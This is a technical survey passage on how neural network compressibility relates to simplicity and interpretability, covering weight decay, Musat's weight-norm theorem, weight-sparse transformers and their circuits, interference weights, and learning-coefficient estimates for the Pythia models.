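Weight decay has little effect on lossless compression because the gaps between neighbouring floating-point values shrink along with the values.

Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) = V · ReLU(Wx), which chooses the class with the highest score. Halving the input to a ReLU unit halves its output, so halving every weight in W and V divides all the scores by four. Their order doesn't change, so the network still chooses the same class. The sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises, also falls fourfold, but the entropy of the exponents, as noted earlier, stays the same.

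The halved network gives the same answers but is less confident. If two classes originally had scores 8 apart, the network gave the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.97%. After halving, the gap is 2 and the probability is 88%. The loss rises, so training would resist this change.

Other changes also preserve the scores. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output the same but usually changes the sum of squared weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that networks allow many such changes, which limits how well any measure affected by them can explain generalisation.

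Weight decay can make a file harder to compress. Suppose the weights start out normally distributed. Half of them matter to the loss and keep their size, while the other half shrink to about a millionth of theirs, as unused weights can in Xu's experiments. A millionth is roughly 2⁻²⁰, so the exponents of the shrunken weights drop by about 20 and hardly overlap with the rest. Distinguishing the two groups takes one extra bit per weight, which raises the entropy of the exponents from 2.54 to 3.54 bits. The compressed file grows from 83% to 86% of its original size in FP32, and from 66% to 72% in BF16.

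Yet half the weights in this file could probably be deleted. Marking each weight as kept or deleted takes 1 bit, and storing the kept half takes 26.5 bits each, so the average is 1 + ½ × 26.5, or about 14.3 bits per weight. That is 45% of the FP32 file. The same training effect therefore worsens the lossless ratio by three percentage points but nearly halves the lossy ratio.

### The smallest weights that can do a job

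Under suitable conditions, small weights do imply a short description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves this for looped transformers. These apply the same layers again and again and gain one memory position at each step, so a network of fixed size can carry out a computation of any length. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ between −M and M. For a string with Kolmogorov complexity K, the theorem states that

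smallest possible ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K / log₂ K

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the minimum is over looped networks of every width that output the string. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The same result holds for functions. The fixed step size rules out the halving trick, because a weight of size δ can only shrink to zero.

One half of the proof turns the weights into a program. Let N be ‖θ‖²/δ². Every non-zero weight contributes at least δ² to the sum of squares, so there are at most N non-zero weights. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing and can be removed, which leaves at most about N units. The program lists the non-zero weights row by row. Recording each weight's column takes about log₂ N bits, and the row counts and values add only a fixed multiple of N bits in total. The program also includes a constant-length simulator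 for looped transformers. K is therefore at most about N log₂ N, so N cannot be much smaller than K / log₂ K.

The other half turns a program into weights. Musat takes the shortest program for the string and stores its K bits in a square matrix whose entries are either 0 or δ. The positions of the non-zero entries encode the program, and each entry can carry nearly log₂ K bits because it has so many possible positions. Two counters step through the rows and columns, and a layer of ReLU units blocks every entry except the one they point to, so the network reads one entry per loop. A fixed set of additional weights acts as a general-purpose computer that runs the program. As K grows, the counters and the computer take up a vanishing share of the weights.

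The approach to the limit is slow. For a program of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 non-zero entries. The theorem therefore gives little guidance for a function as simple as modular addition, which has a program of a few dozen bytes. It also does not apply to the networks in the grokking experiments, which have no loop and store their weights in floating point.

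The theorem is about the best possible weights, and Musat says explicitly that the results do not cover training. A procedure that always found the smallest weights would estimate Kolmogorov complexity to within a constant factor, which no program can do. The results include a guarantee for minimising the loss plus a weight penalty, but it assumes that someone has found the global minimum and matched the strength of the penalty to the length of the shortest description of the data, which nobody knows in advance.

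Musat also tried and failed to extend the result from the smallest weights to random ones. If a looped network's weights are drawn independently at random, then as the network gets wider, either almost no such networks have a small sum of squared weights or almost none ever output anything.

Even the network in the proof would be hard to read. A shortest program cannot be compressed further, so the positions that encode it look random. The rest of the weights are the same whatever the program does. A person inspecting the matrix would have to decode and understand the program to learn what algorithm the network runs.

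### A lookup table with an excellent compression ratio

The matrix in Musat's proof can store any string of bits, including a table of memorised answers, and ordinary networks can also store tables compactly. Suppose a network has to memorise 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. By the counting argument, almost every such list needs about 1,000 bits. A million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits, so the labels need only 0.003% of that space.

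We can easily construct a network that comes close to this. Each of the 1,000 examples has its own input, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The network has 999 hidden ReLU units without biases and a single output with a constant, which makes exactly a million parameters. The first hidden unit's incoming weights are the labels, 0 or 1, and its outgoing weight is 1. All other parameters are zero. The network returns the right label for every example but contains no rule, because the labels don't follow one.

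An ideal code would compress this file to a little over 0.003% of its original size. ZIP, which shrinks long runs of zeros about a thousandfold, would compress it to roughly 0.1%. The modular addition networks that probably use the rotation algorithm compress to an estimated 2 or 3%. By this measure, the lookup table looks far simpler than the clean algorithm.

Training without penalties is unlikely to produce such a tidy lookup table, but penalties push a memorising network towards one by shrinking weights that aren't needed to fit the labels. A heavily penalised network that memorises can therefore be more compressible than an unpenalised one that has learned a rule.

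As with modular addition, the absolute size is more informative than the ratio. The compressed weights, the decoder and the code that runs the network would together have to take well under 1,000 bits to rule out a table of arbitrary labels.

### Repetition imposed during training

Researchers can also build compressibility into a network by forcing its weights to repeat. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed by some of the same researchers who estimated complexity from blocks of bits. They cut the weights into short blocks of s numbers. After each training step, they pick k − 1 of the current blocks at random, add a block of zeros, and replace every block in the network with the closest of these k "motifs". Training then continues from the altered weights.

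A description of the final network needs only the motifs and a list (the "mosaic") that records which motif goes where. With m blocks and q bits per number, this takes at most

ksq + m⌈log₂ k⌉ bits

plus a constant, where the brackets mean rounding up. The first term pays for the motifs and the second for the list.

One test used Tiny-ViT, a small transformer for images, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With blocks of two weights and one motif for every 20 blocks, it classified 86.99% of test images correctly, compared with 86.56% for ordinary training. Its description takes 33% of the original FP32 size, or 10.6 bits per weight, with 9 bits for the list and 1.6 for the motifs. This size comes from the formula, not from running a compressor.

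Stronger repetition reduced accuracy. Tiny-ViT's accuracy fell to 76.9% with one motif per 1,000 blocks. Swin-B, a larger, fine-tuned image model, kept its accuracy of about 90% with blocks of two but dropped to between 82 and 84% with blocks of four. The language model SmolLM2 got slightly worse even with blocks of two, as its perplexity rose from 9.55 to between 9.74 and 9.86.

Compression to a third of the original size is also not very impressive, because random normal weights in BF16 need about the same 10.5 bits each. Tiny-ViT trained with weights rounded to 4 bits reached 86.9% accuracy at an eighth of the FP32 size, without any repeated blocks. Rounding to 2 bits reduced accuracy to 74.2%.

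The experiment supports the claim that compressible solutions exist, because it shows that compressible weights can match the performance of unconstrained ones. But the compressibility comes from the constraint. The researchers choose the motifs at random from the current weights, so the motifs need not correspond to any step of an algorithm. They also didn't look for an algorithm in either version of the network. They found that the repeated weights lie in a different region of weight space from the unconstrained solution, and they take this as a sign that the networks compute comparable functions in different ways.

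Fewer than 1% of the motifs consist of zeros, so pruning would not have revealed this structure. The researchers' other measure, the block method applied to the signs of the weights, also missed it in Tiny-ViT. The network with blocks of two scored 100% of its randomly initialised counterpart, although the description is a third of the size of the FP32 file. The researchers explain that the method becomes uninformative for large models, where its table of small blocks runs out of new patterns. The method can therefore miss a regularity that people put there on purpose, though it did detect the repetition in a smaller fully connected network.

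### Training noise that makes weights easier to prune

Networks can become compressible without an explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each training step from a small random batch of examples, so every step contains noise. Larger steps and smaller batches increase this noise. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) connects it to how well a network can be pruned.

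Weights can be compressible because their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above x falls only like x^(−α), with α below 2, so a few values are far larger than the rest. For α = 1.5, the largest 1% of a million values typically account for about 97% of the sum of squares, compared with 8% for a normal distribution. Barsbey and colleagues prove that if a network's weights are independent draws from such a distribution, pruning all but the largest 1%, or any other chosen fraction, causes an arbitrarily small relative error in the weights, provided the network is large enough.

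They tested this with fully connected and convolutional networks on images, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training examples. Those trained with a higher ratio of step size to batch size had heavier-tailed weights and kept more of their accuracy after pruning. But removing whole units from the fully connected networks worked poorly, and the one layer whose distribution they show in detail had an α of about 1.95, just below the 2 of a normal distribution. ZIP would not compress such networks better, since heavier tails tend to raise the entropy of the exponents.

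Heavier tails also correlated with better accuracy on new images, so the experiments do not show whether noise made the weights prunable directly or helped the networks find better solutions that happened to be prunable.

*Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* (Wan, Barsbey and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can make weights compressible directly, by adding heavy-tailed noise to them at every step. The paper proves this for a network with one hidden layer and fixed outgoing weights, without assuming that the weights are independent or heavy-tailed. For any chosen fraction of units to keep, deleting the rest causes only a small relative error with high probability, provided the network is wide enough and the training steps are small enough. In experiments beyond this simple case, the networks tolerated pruning well, though the noise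 slightly lowered their accuracy before pruning.

This theorem measures error relative to the total size of the weights, and a few enormous, noise-driven units account for most of that total. A small error therefore does not guarantee that the pruned network gives the same answers. The theorem places conditions on the smoothness of the network and the loss, and on how large certain averages over the data can be, but it does not require the labels to follow any rule. A network trained with this noise on random labels could meet all its conditions and become just as compressible.

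## Transformers trained to have mostly zero weights

Training can set a hard limit on how many weights may differ from zero, instead of penalising weights. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models this way to find out whether it makes the networks easier to understand. They therefore chose in advance how compressible the networks would be, then measured how easy they were to understand.

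### Forcing the zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) in Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They steadily reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. The optimiser still calculated an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

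The networks also have one dense table, which scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries.

The chosen limit on non-zero weights largely determines the compression ratio. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, an ideal code needs about 11 bits to record its position and about 26 bits for its FP32 value. Every 1,000 weights therefore compress from 32,000 bits to about 37, a ratio of about 0.12%. A network trained on random text under the same limit would have nearly the same ratio, so the ratio is not evidence of what these networks learned.

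### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are individual units, channels inside the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

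To find a small circuit, the researchers give every node an on-off switch. With the weights fixed, they train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data (mean ablation). The target loss is usually 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The search guarantees that the circuit is sufficient for the task when every other node is frozen at its average. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit is necessary by freezing it and leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task dropped severely.

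### How one network closes a string

A Python string can use single or double quotes, but the closing quote must match the opening one. The circuit for matching the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position and copies "values" mainly from the positions that match best.

1. Two units in the first layer read the opening token. One responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes. This takes two edges.
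2. Both units write to the same two coordinates of the residual stream, which takes four edges. One coordinate is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first coordinate as its key and the second as its value, which takes two edges. The query is constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the current position.
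4. The last edge writes the type to a coordinate that favours the matching closing quote.

This counts as a clean algorithm because Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of the nodes by changing the nodes' values. Of the 41 edges between the four main components and the rest of the network, 32 play no part in this task.

Another circuit made some of the network's mistakes predictable. The network has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input caused the predicted mistakes, and long lists did so even in the unpruned network. These results are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the search for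 a small circuit was not designed to predict such failures.

### Smaller circuits and weaker networks

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse network with a dense one that had the same loss on ordinary code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse network's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Making a network of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Training it longer improves its predictions but generally enlarges the circuits.

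Both improve if the network gets larger while the number of non-zero weights stays the same, because each unit then has fewer connections. But the description gets slightly longer. If 0.9 million non-zero weights are spread over 475 million positions instead of 30 million, recording each position takes about 10.4 bits instead of 6.4. With 26 bits per value, the description grows by about 12%. The more readable network therefore has a longer description, even though its compression ratio improves from 3.2% to 0.2%.

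Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

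### Circuits that pruning creates

A small circuit can solve a task differently from the full network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse networks had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the network had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

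The choice of nodes can itself encode the answer, as the masks over random weights did in image classifiers. For example, choosing 30 of 10,000 nodes can encode about 290 bits, while sorting the task's ten names into two groups takes at most 10 bits.

Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. In another test, the network had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman, so it could choose correctly by picking the opposite gender to the second person's. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full network gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average.

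Drori points out that these results cast doubt on the pruning method, not on sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their mean activation, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. A commenter on the post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit could not depend on one convenient combination being off.

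### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They delete one weight and record where in a body of text the network's predictions change most. They then show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one function returns true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

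They score each guess by deleting the weight everywhere except where the function holds. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₋ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight active only where the function holds. Then

recovery = (L₋ − L_f) / (L₋ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's benefit comes from positions where the function holds. The inverse is the same calculation with the weight active only where the function does not hold, and it should be near 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. In the strictest version, the average score over ten samples of new text must reliably meet the standard.

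| Network | Same text | New text, one sample | New text, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the non-zero weights tested. The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse networks and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These figures match the results of the more lenient test with one sample. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse network's weights pass about six times as often as the dense network's.

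Sparse networks have many more weights whose deletion noticeably raises the loss, and about a quarter of those weights pass. Dense networks spread their computation over so many weights that few have a large effect alone. This explains part of the gap, but sparse networks also do better among weights with similar effects.

Even in the best network, 85% of the non-zero weights fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound, because short functions of nearby tokens cannot express every role a weight might have. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back. The result depends on which patterns the chosen language can express, as it does with compressors.

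The explanations describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They are also longer than the weights. The median function for the network from Gao and colleagues has 186 characters, or about 1,500 bits, while a weight and its position take about 37 bits. An explanation can therefore make a weight easier to understand without shortening the description of the network.

### Connections that no algorithm needs

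In a dense network, even a strong connection may contribute nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each input token writes to a residual stream of 256 coordinates, and each possible output reads from it. Multiplying what a token writes by what an output reads gives the "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between them.

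There are 16.8 million such connections between tokens and outputs, but only 2.1 million numbers determine them. Training therefore cannot set each connection independently, and strengthening a useful connection also changes others. Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a connection between interpretable parts of the network that is irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

One example is the token "IN", which comes just before the final "E" in ACETYLCHOLINE. Its strongest direct connection favours the ending "utions", even though that ending never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection exists only because the two tokens share the residual stream with thousands of others.

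Turner and colleagues score every connection by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. For a direct connection of strength w to an output with probability p, this is

½ w² p(1 − p)

averaged over the text, counting zero wherever the input token is absent. A connection of strength 2 to an output with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A connection of strength 0.5 to an output with a probability of one half scores 0.031, over 15,000 times as much. Large weights can therefore be unimportant.

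The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed. Harmful connections have a negative score because removing them lowers the loss. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective connections. Across the network, the most effective connections are almost all helpful, while moderately effective ones are a mix of helpful and harmful.

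To examine the whole network, the researchers replaced its middle units with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret and added a correction for the resulting error. Written out in full, this version has 331 million connections, more than 100 times the original number of weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections had positive average helpfulness. About 2.4% of all connections would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, which is still 8 million numbers, almost three times as many as in the original file.

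A full list of the connections must include the one from "IN" to "utions", which takes up space although no useful procedure needs it. The original file does not store this connection separately, since it follows from the 256 numbers for each token. Deleting it would require changing those numbers, which would also change thousands of other connections. A program containing only the useful connections would need extra bits to reproduce the weights exactly. The original file is compact because connections share coordinates, but this sharing also creates interference that makes the file hard to read.

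The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to avoid interference weights, though at a "terrible cost" in training. But Gao and colleagues still found concepts in their sparse networks that were spread over several nodes, and those nodes also had other functions.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

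These experiments support the claim that forcing most weights to zero makes circuits smaller and individual weights easier to explain. They do not show that networks are readable when they become compressible without this constraint. A zero weight removes a connection that a reader would have to consider, but a low-rank matrix or a set of repeated blocks can save as many bits while leaving every unit connected to every other.

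A network can also be readable without having many zero weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, let only 8 of the 8,192 units in each middle layer be active at a time but put no limit on the weights. Given descriptions of single units, a language model predicted when they would be active and was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense network with the same loss was harder to read, even though it had fewer weights. It had an eighth as many units in these layers, and the language model was right about them 61% of the time. When the researchers trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense unit mixed the roles of about 150 sparse units.

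A readable circuit in a sparse network also doesn't show that a dense network uses the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues tested for a connection by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse network's record of the quote type from double to single and passed the change through the bridge. The dense network then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense network evidently has a usable record of the quote type, but it may produce and use that record differently. The training also rewarded the sparse network for matching the dense one, so their agreement is weak evidence about sparse networks trained separately.

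Another approach starts from the dense network's weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each dense matrix as a product of two sparse ones and look for circuits in the result. On several tasks, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods whose replacements were equally faithful to the original network. But when they replaced all 48 attention and middle-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated, so they retrained the remaining non-zero values to correct them. The circuits they found belong to this retrained approximation, and showing that the original network uses them would require intervening on that network's weights.

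## Compressibility and complexity in the Pythia language models

Nobody has written down the full algorithm of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check a compressed one against a known answer, as they can with modular addition. They can still test whether models that tolerate a lot of lossy compression are also simple by some other measure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. It uses the local learning coefficient as the other measure, as Manning-Coe and colleagues did in their grokking experiments.

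### Counting the weight settings that work

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which can lie between −1 and 1, and its loss is w². The loss stays within a tolerance ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, so a fraction ε^(1/2) of the range is good enough. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the fraction is ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, w has to be within 0.01 of zero for the first loss, but only within 0.1 for the second. Specifying a hundredth of the range takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and specifying a tenth takes about 3.3. The second loss therefore needs half as many bits, and this remains true however small the tolerance gets.

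The learning coefficient λ is the exponent in this relation, so it is 1/2 for the first weight and 1/4 for the second. For a network with many weights, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

as ε approaches zero. Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, which is 1 in both examples. Specifying a good enough setting therefore takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. The coefficient is local if it counts only settings near the trained weights.

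Steepness alone does not change the coefficient. A loss of 100w² makes the good range ten times narrower than w² does, so specifying the weight takes 3.3 more bits at every tolerance, but the exponent is still 1/2. If each of d weights has its own quadratic loss, the coefficient is d/2, the largest value it can take. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

The coefficient avoids two problems with ordinary compressors. The random incoming weights of useless units don't raise it. Rotating a network's residual stream also leaves the coefficient the same, because a rotation changes neither the loss nor the volume.

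### From volumes to message lengths

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest message describing both the model and the data. Suppose a sender and a receiver have agreed on a network architecture. The sender first describes a particular model, then encodes the data with it, using log₂(1/p) bits for each example to which the model assigns probability p. A more precise description of the model makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

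The classical theory covers regular models, in which every setting of the parameters gives different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction. With n examples, the data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n, so describing it more precisely wastes bits. Each parameter therefore takes about ½ log₂ n bits to describe, and d parameters take about (d/2) log₂ n bits.

Neural networks are singular, which means that they break these assumptions. Many settings of the weights can give the same predictions, and the loss may be flat in some directions. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models. Urdshals and colleagues use it to prove that a two-part code exists whose message exceeds the length of an ideal code for the data by only

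λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that does not grow with n. For example, a regular model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples costs roughly 10,000 bits to describe. A singular model of the same size with λ = 100 would cost about 2,000.

The code behind the theorem gives shorter names to models that take up more of the weight space. The sender and receiver choose a finite set of representative models, so that every possible model is close to one of them. Each representative's name has length log(total volume / volume of weight settings that nearly match it). When the tolerance for a match shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the volume formula gives a length of λ log n. The message identifies a set of predictions and need not reproduce any weight file. Nobody could build such a list of representatives for a real language model, so the theorem doesn't provide a compressor.

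It also makes the restrictive assumptions that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution of the data exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full-length passage of text as one example, which makes independence a reasonable description of how training supplies the text. They say their framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

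The critical essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more basic difficulty. The theory is exact in the limit of infinite data, but with finite data its errors may be very large for a network with many parameters. Its guarantees also assume that the flat directions are exactly flat. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has a coefficient of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But once w is well above 0.1, the quartic term dominates, and the loss behaves as though the coefficient were 1/4. A measurement at any practical tolerance could therefore miss the true coefficient and still describe the loss well at that tolerance.

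### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Instead, researchers start from the trained weights w* and let them wander at random, in such a way that they visit low-loss settings more often. The probability of visiting a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the loss, nβ controls how strongly the walk avoids high losses, and γ is the strength of a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss during the walk.

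The single-weight example shows why this works. Without the spring, the wandering weight's average loss is 1/(2nβ) if the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) if it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

The spring changes the result. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. If a weight has a loss of ½hw² and the walk follows the formula above, its contribution to the estimate is

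½ · h / (h + 10)

In theory, every weight with h above zero contributes 1/2. With these settings, a weight with h = 10 contributes 1/4 and a weight with h = 0.01 contributes 0.0005. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, which should not affect the coefficient, and weights with a small effect on the loss add almost nothing to it.

This may be one reason the estimates are so low. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as unrealistic. The walks are also short, at 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 for those with a billion parameters or more, although a single estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The choice of β affects the results, though in theory it shouldn't, and the only theoretically justified value was too small to give stable estimates.

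The method gives accurate answers for deep linear networks, whose true coefficients can be calculated. A commenter on *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* was not convinced by this evidence when it came to large non-linear networks, and described the measurements on those networks as promising but not yet robust. Urdshals and colleagues use the same settings for every training stage of a model and compare stages only within that model, hypothesizing that any bias then affects all the stages alike.

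### Compressing the models

The experiments use Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

Their main method is quantisation. They clip every weight to a range from −m to m, round it to the nearest of a fixed number of equally spaced levels, and search for the m that gives the lowest loss. They then find the smallest number of levels that keeps the loss within 0.5 of its original value. A model that needs more levels is less compressible. They chose 0.5 because the loss tends to rise much faster beyond about there. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

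An increase of 0.5 nats in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, so a model with a perplexity of 10 would rise to 16.5. Nobody would use a model that damaged if the original was available. The tolerance is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how far a user could compress one.

| Compression method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding within the best range | Models with a higher coefficient need more levels, and the relation is close to linear for selected stages of training |
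| Rounding within a range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but further from linear |
| Low-rank approximation of some layers | Models with a higher coefficient mostly need to keep more parameters |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher coefficient mostly tolerate less noise |
| Random noise of equal size on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

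For quantisation, straight lines explain at least 98% of the variation in the number of levels (R² ≥ 0.98). But the researchers fitted each line to a range of training stages and left out those that did not follow it. The quantisation procedure failed on the 14- and 70-million-parameter models at step 90,000. With low-rank approximation, the curve for the largest model flattened late in training, perhaps because the model's loss began to rise sharply only after increasing by 1 to 1.5. Changes in the size of the weights during training probably complicate the results for noise of equal size.

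The straight lines are also not quite what the theory predicts. According to Urdshals and colleagues' informal argument, the number of bits per weight should be about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

If the coefficient doubles, the number of bits should double too. A model that needed 4 bits per weight (16 levels) would then need 8 bits (256 levels). In the plots, the number of levels rises linearly, which can match this prediction only over a narrow range.

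The formula's absolute predictions do not fit. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so for a model with a billion parameters and a coefficient of 500, the formula predicts less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The coarsest grid that the method allows has three values and takes about 1.6 bits per weight. The formula omits constants that become negligible only as ε approaches zero, so they still matter at 0.5.

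The argument also overlooks the shape of the low-loss region. The formula assumes that rounding is safe if one cell of the grid has no more volume than this region. For example, a model could have two weights between −1 and 1 and a loss of w², where w is the first weight and the second has no effect. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip, so it doesn't fit inside. A grid with equal spacing for all weights therefore can't take full advantage of the weight that doesn't matter.

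Training time could also produce much of the correlation. In most of the models, the coefficient and the number of levels needed both rise steadily during training, and the curves look similar whether the levels are plotted against training steps or against the coefficient. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. A stronger test would train several models of the same size for the same length of time, with different random seeds or data, and check whether those with higher coefficients were harder to compress. Manning-Coe and colleagues' modular addition networks give some reason to doubt that they would be, since their compressibility under pruning did not follow the coefficient.

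### Whether large models leave weights unused

The Pythia results are relevant to a dispute about how far language models should compress. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 debate between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq, Bushnaq argued that a network that works well on new data must contain something simpler than its weights. He compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to a polynomial of degree 175 billion fitted to the same text. The polynomial would use all its coefficients to store the training data, like a lookup table, and fail on anything new. GPT-3 works well on new text, so Bushnaq concluded that it must run an algorithm with a short description.

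Bushnaq used singular learning theory to explain how training could find a clean algorithm. Classical statistics penalises a model for every parameter, but in singular learning theory a model effectively has one fewer parameter if equally good solutions form a line in weight space, and two fewer if they form a plane. A commenter objected that ordinary training puts no pressure on networks to be simple. Bushnaq replied that the preference for simplicity comes from the shape of the loss and exists with basically any optimiser, even without explicit regularisation.

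The opposing view in online discussions is that a well-trained language model has little spare capacity. After it finds a good general algorithm that uses a small fraction of its weights, it keeps learning more algorithms, because there is always some way to predict text better, and it can use any remaining capacity to memorise facts. Supporters of this view point out that pruning most of a good model's weights damages it badly. They suspect that reports of extreme compressibility come from poorly trained models or from tests that miss the damage.

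One reply to the pruning evidence is that an algorithm could be spread over all the weights, so that deleting any of them would break it. The rotated network described earlier shows that this is possible. Sceptics answer that researchers have also tried removing the directions in weight space along which the loss curves least, and this did not reveal massive redundancy either.

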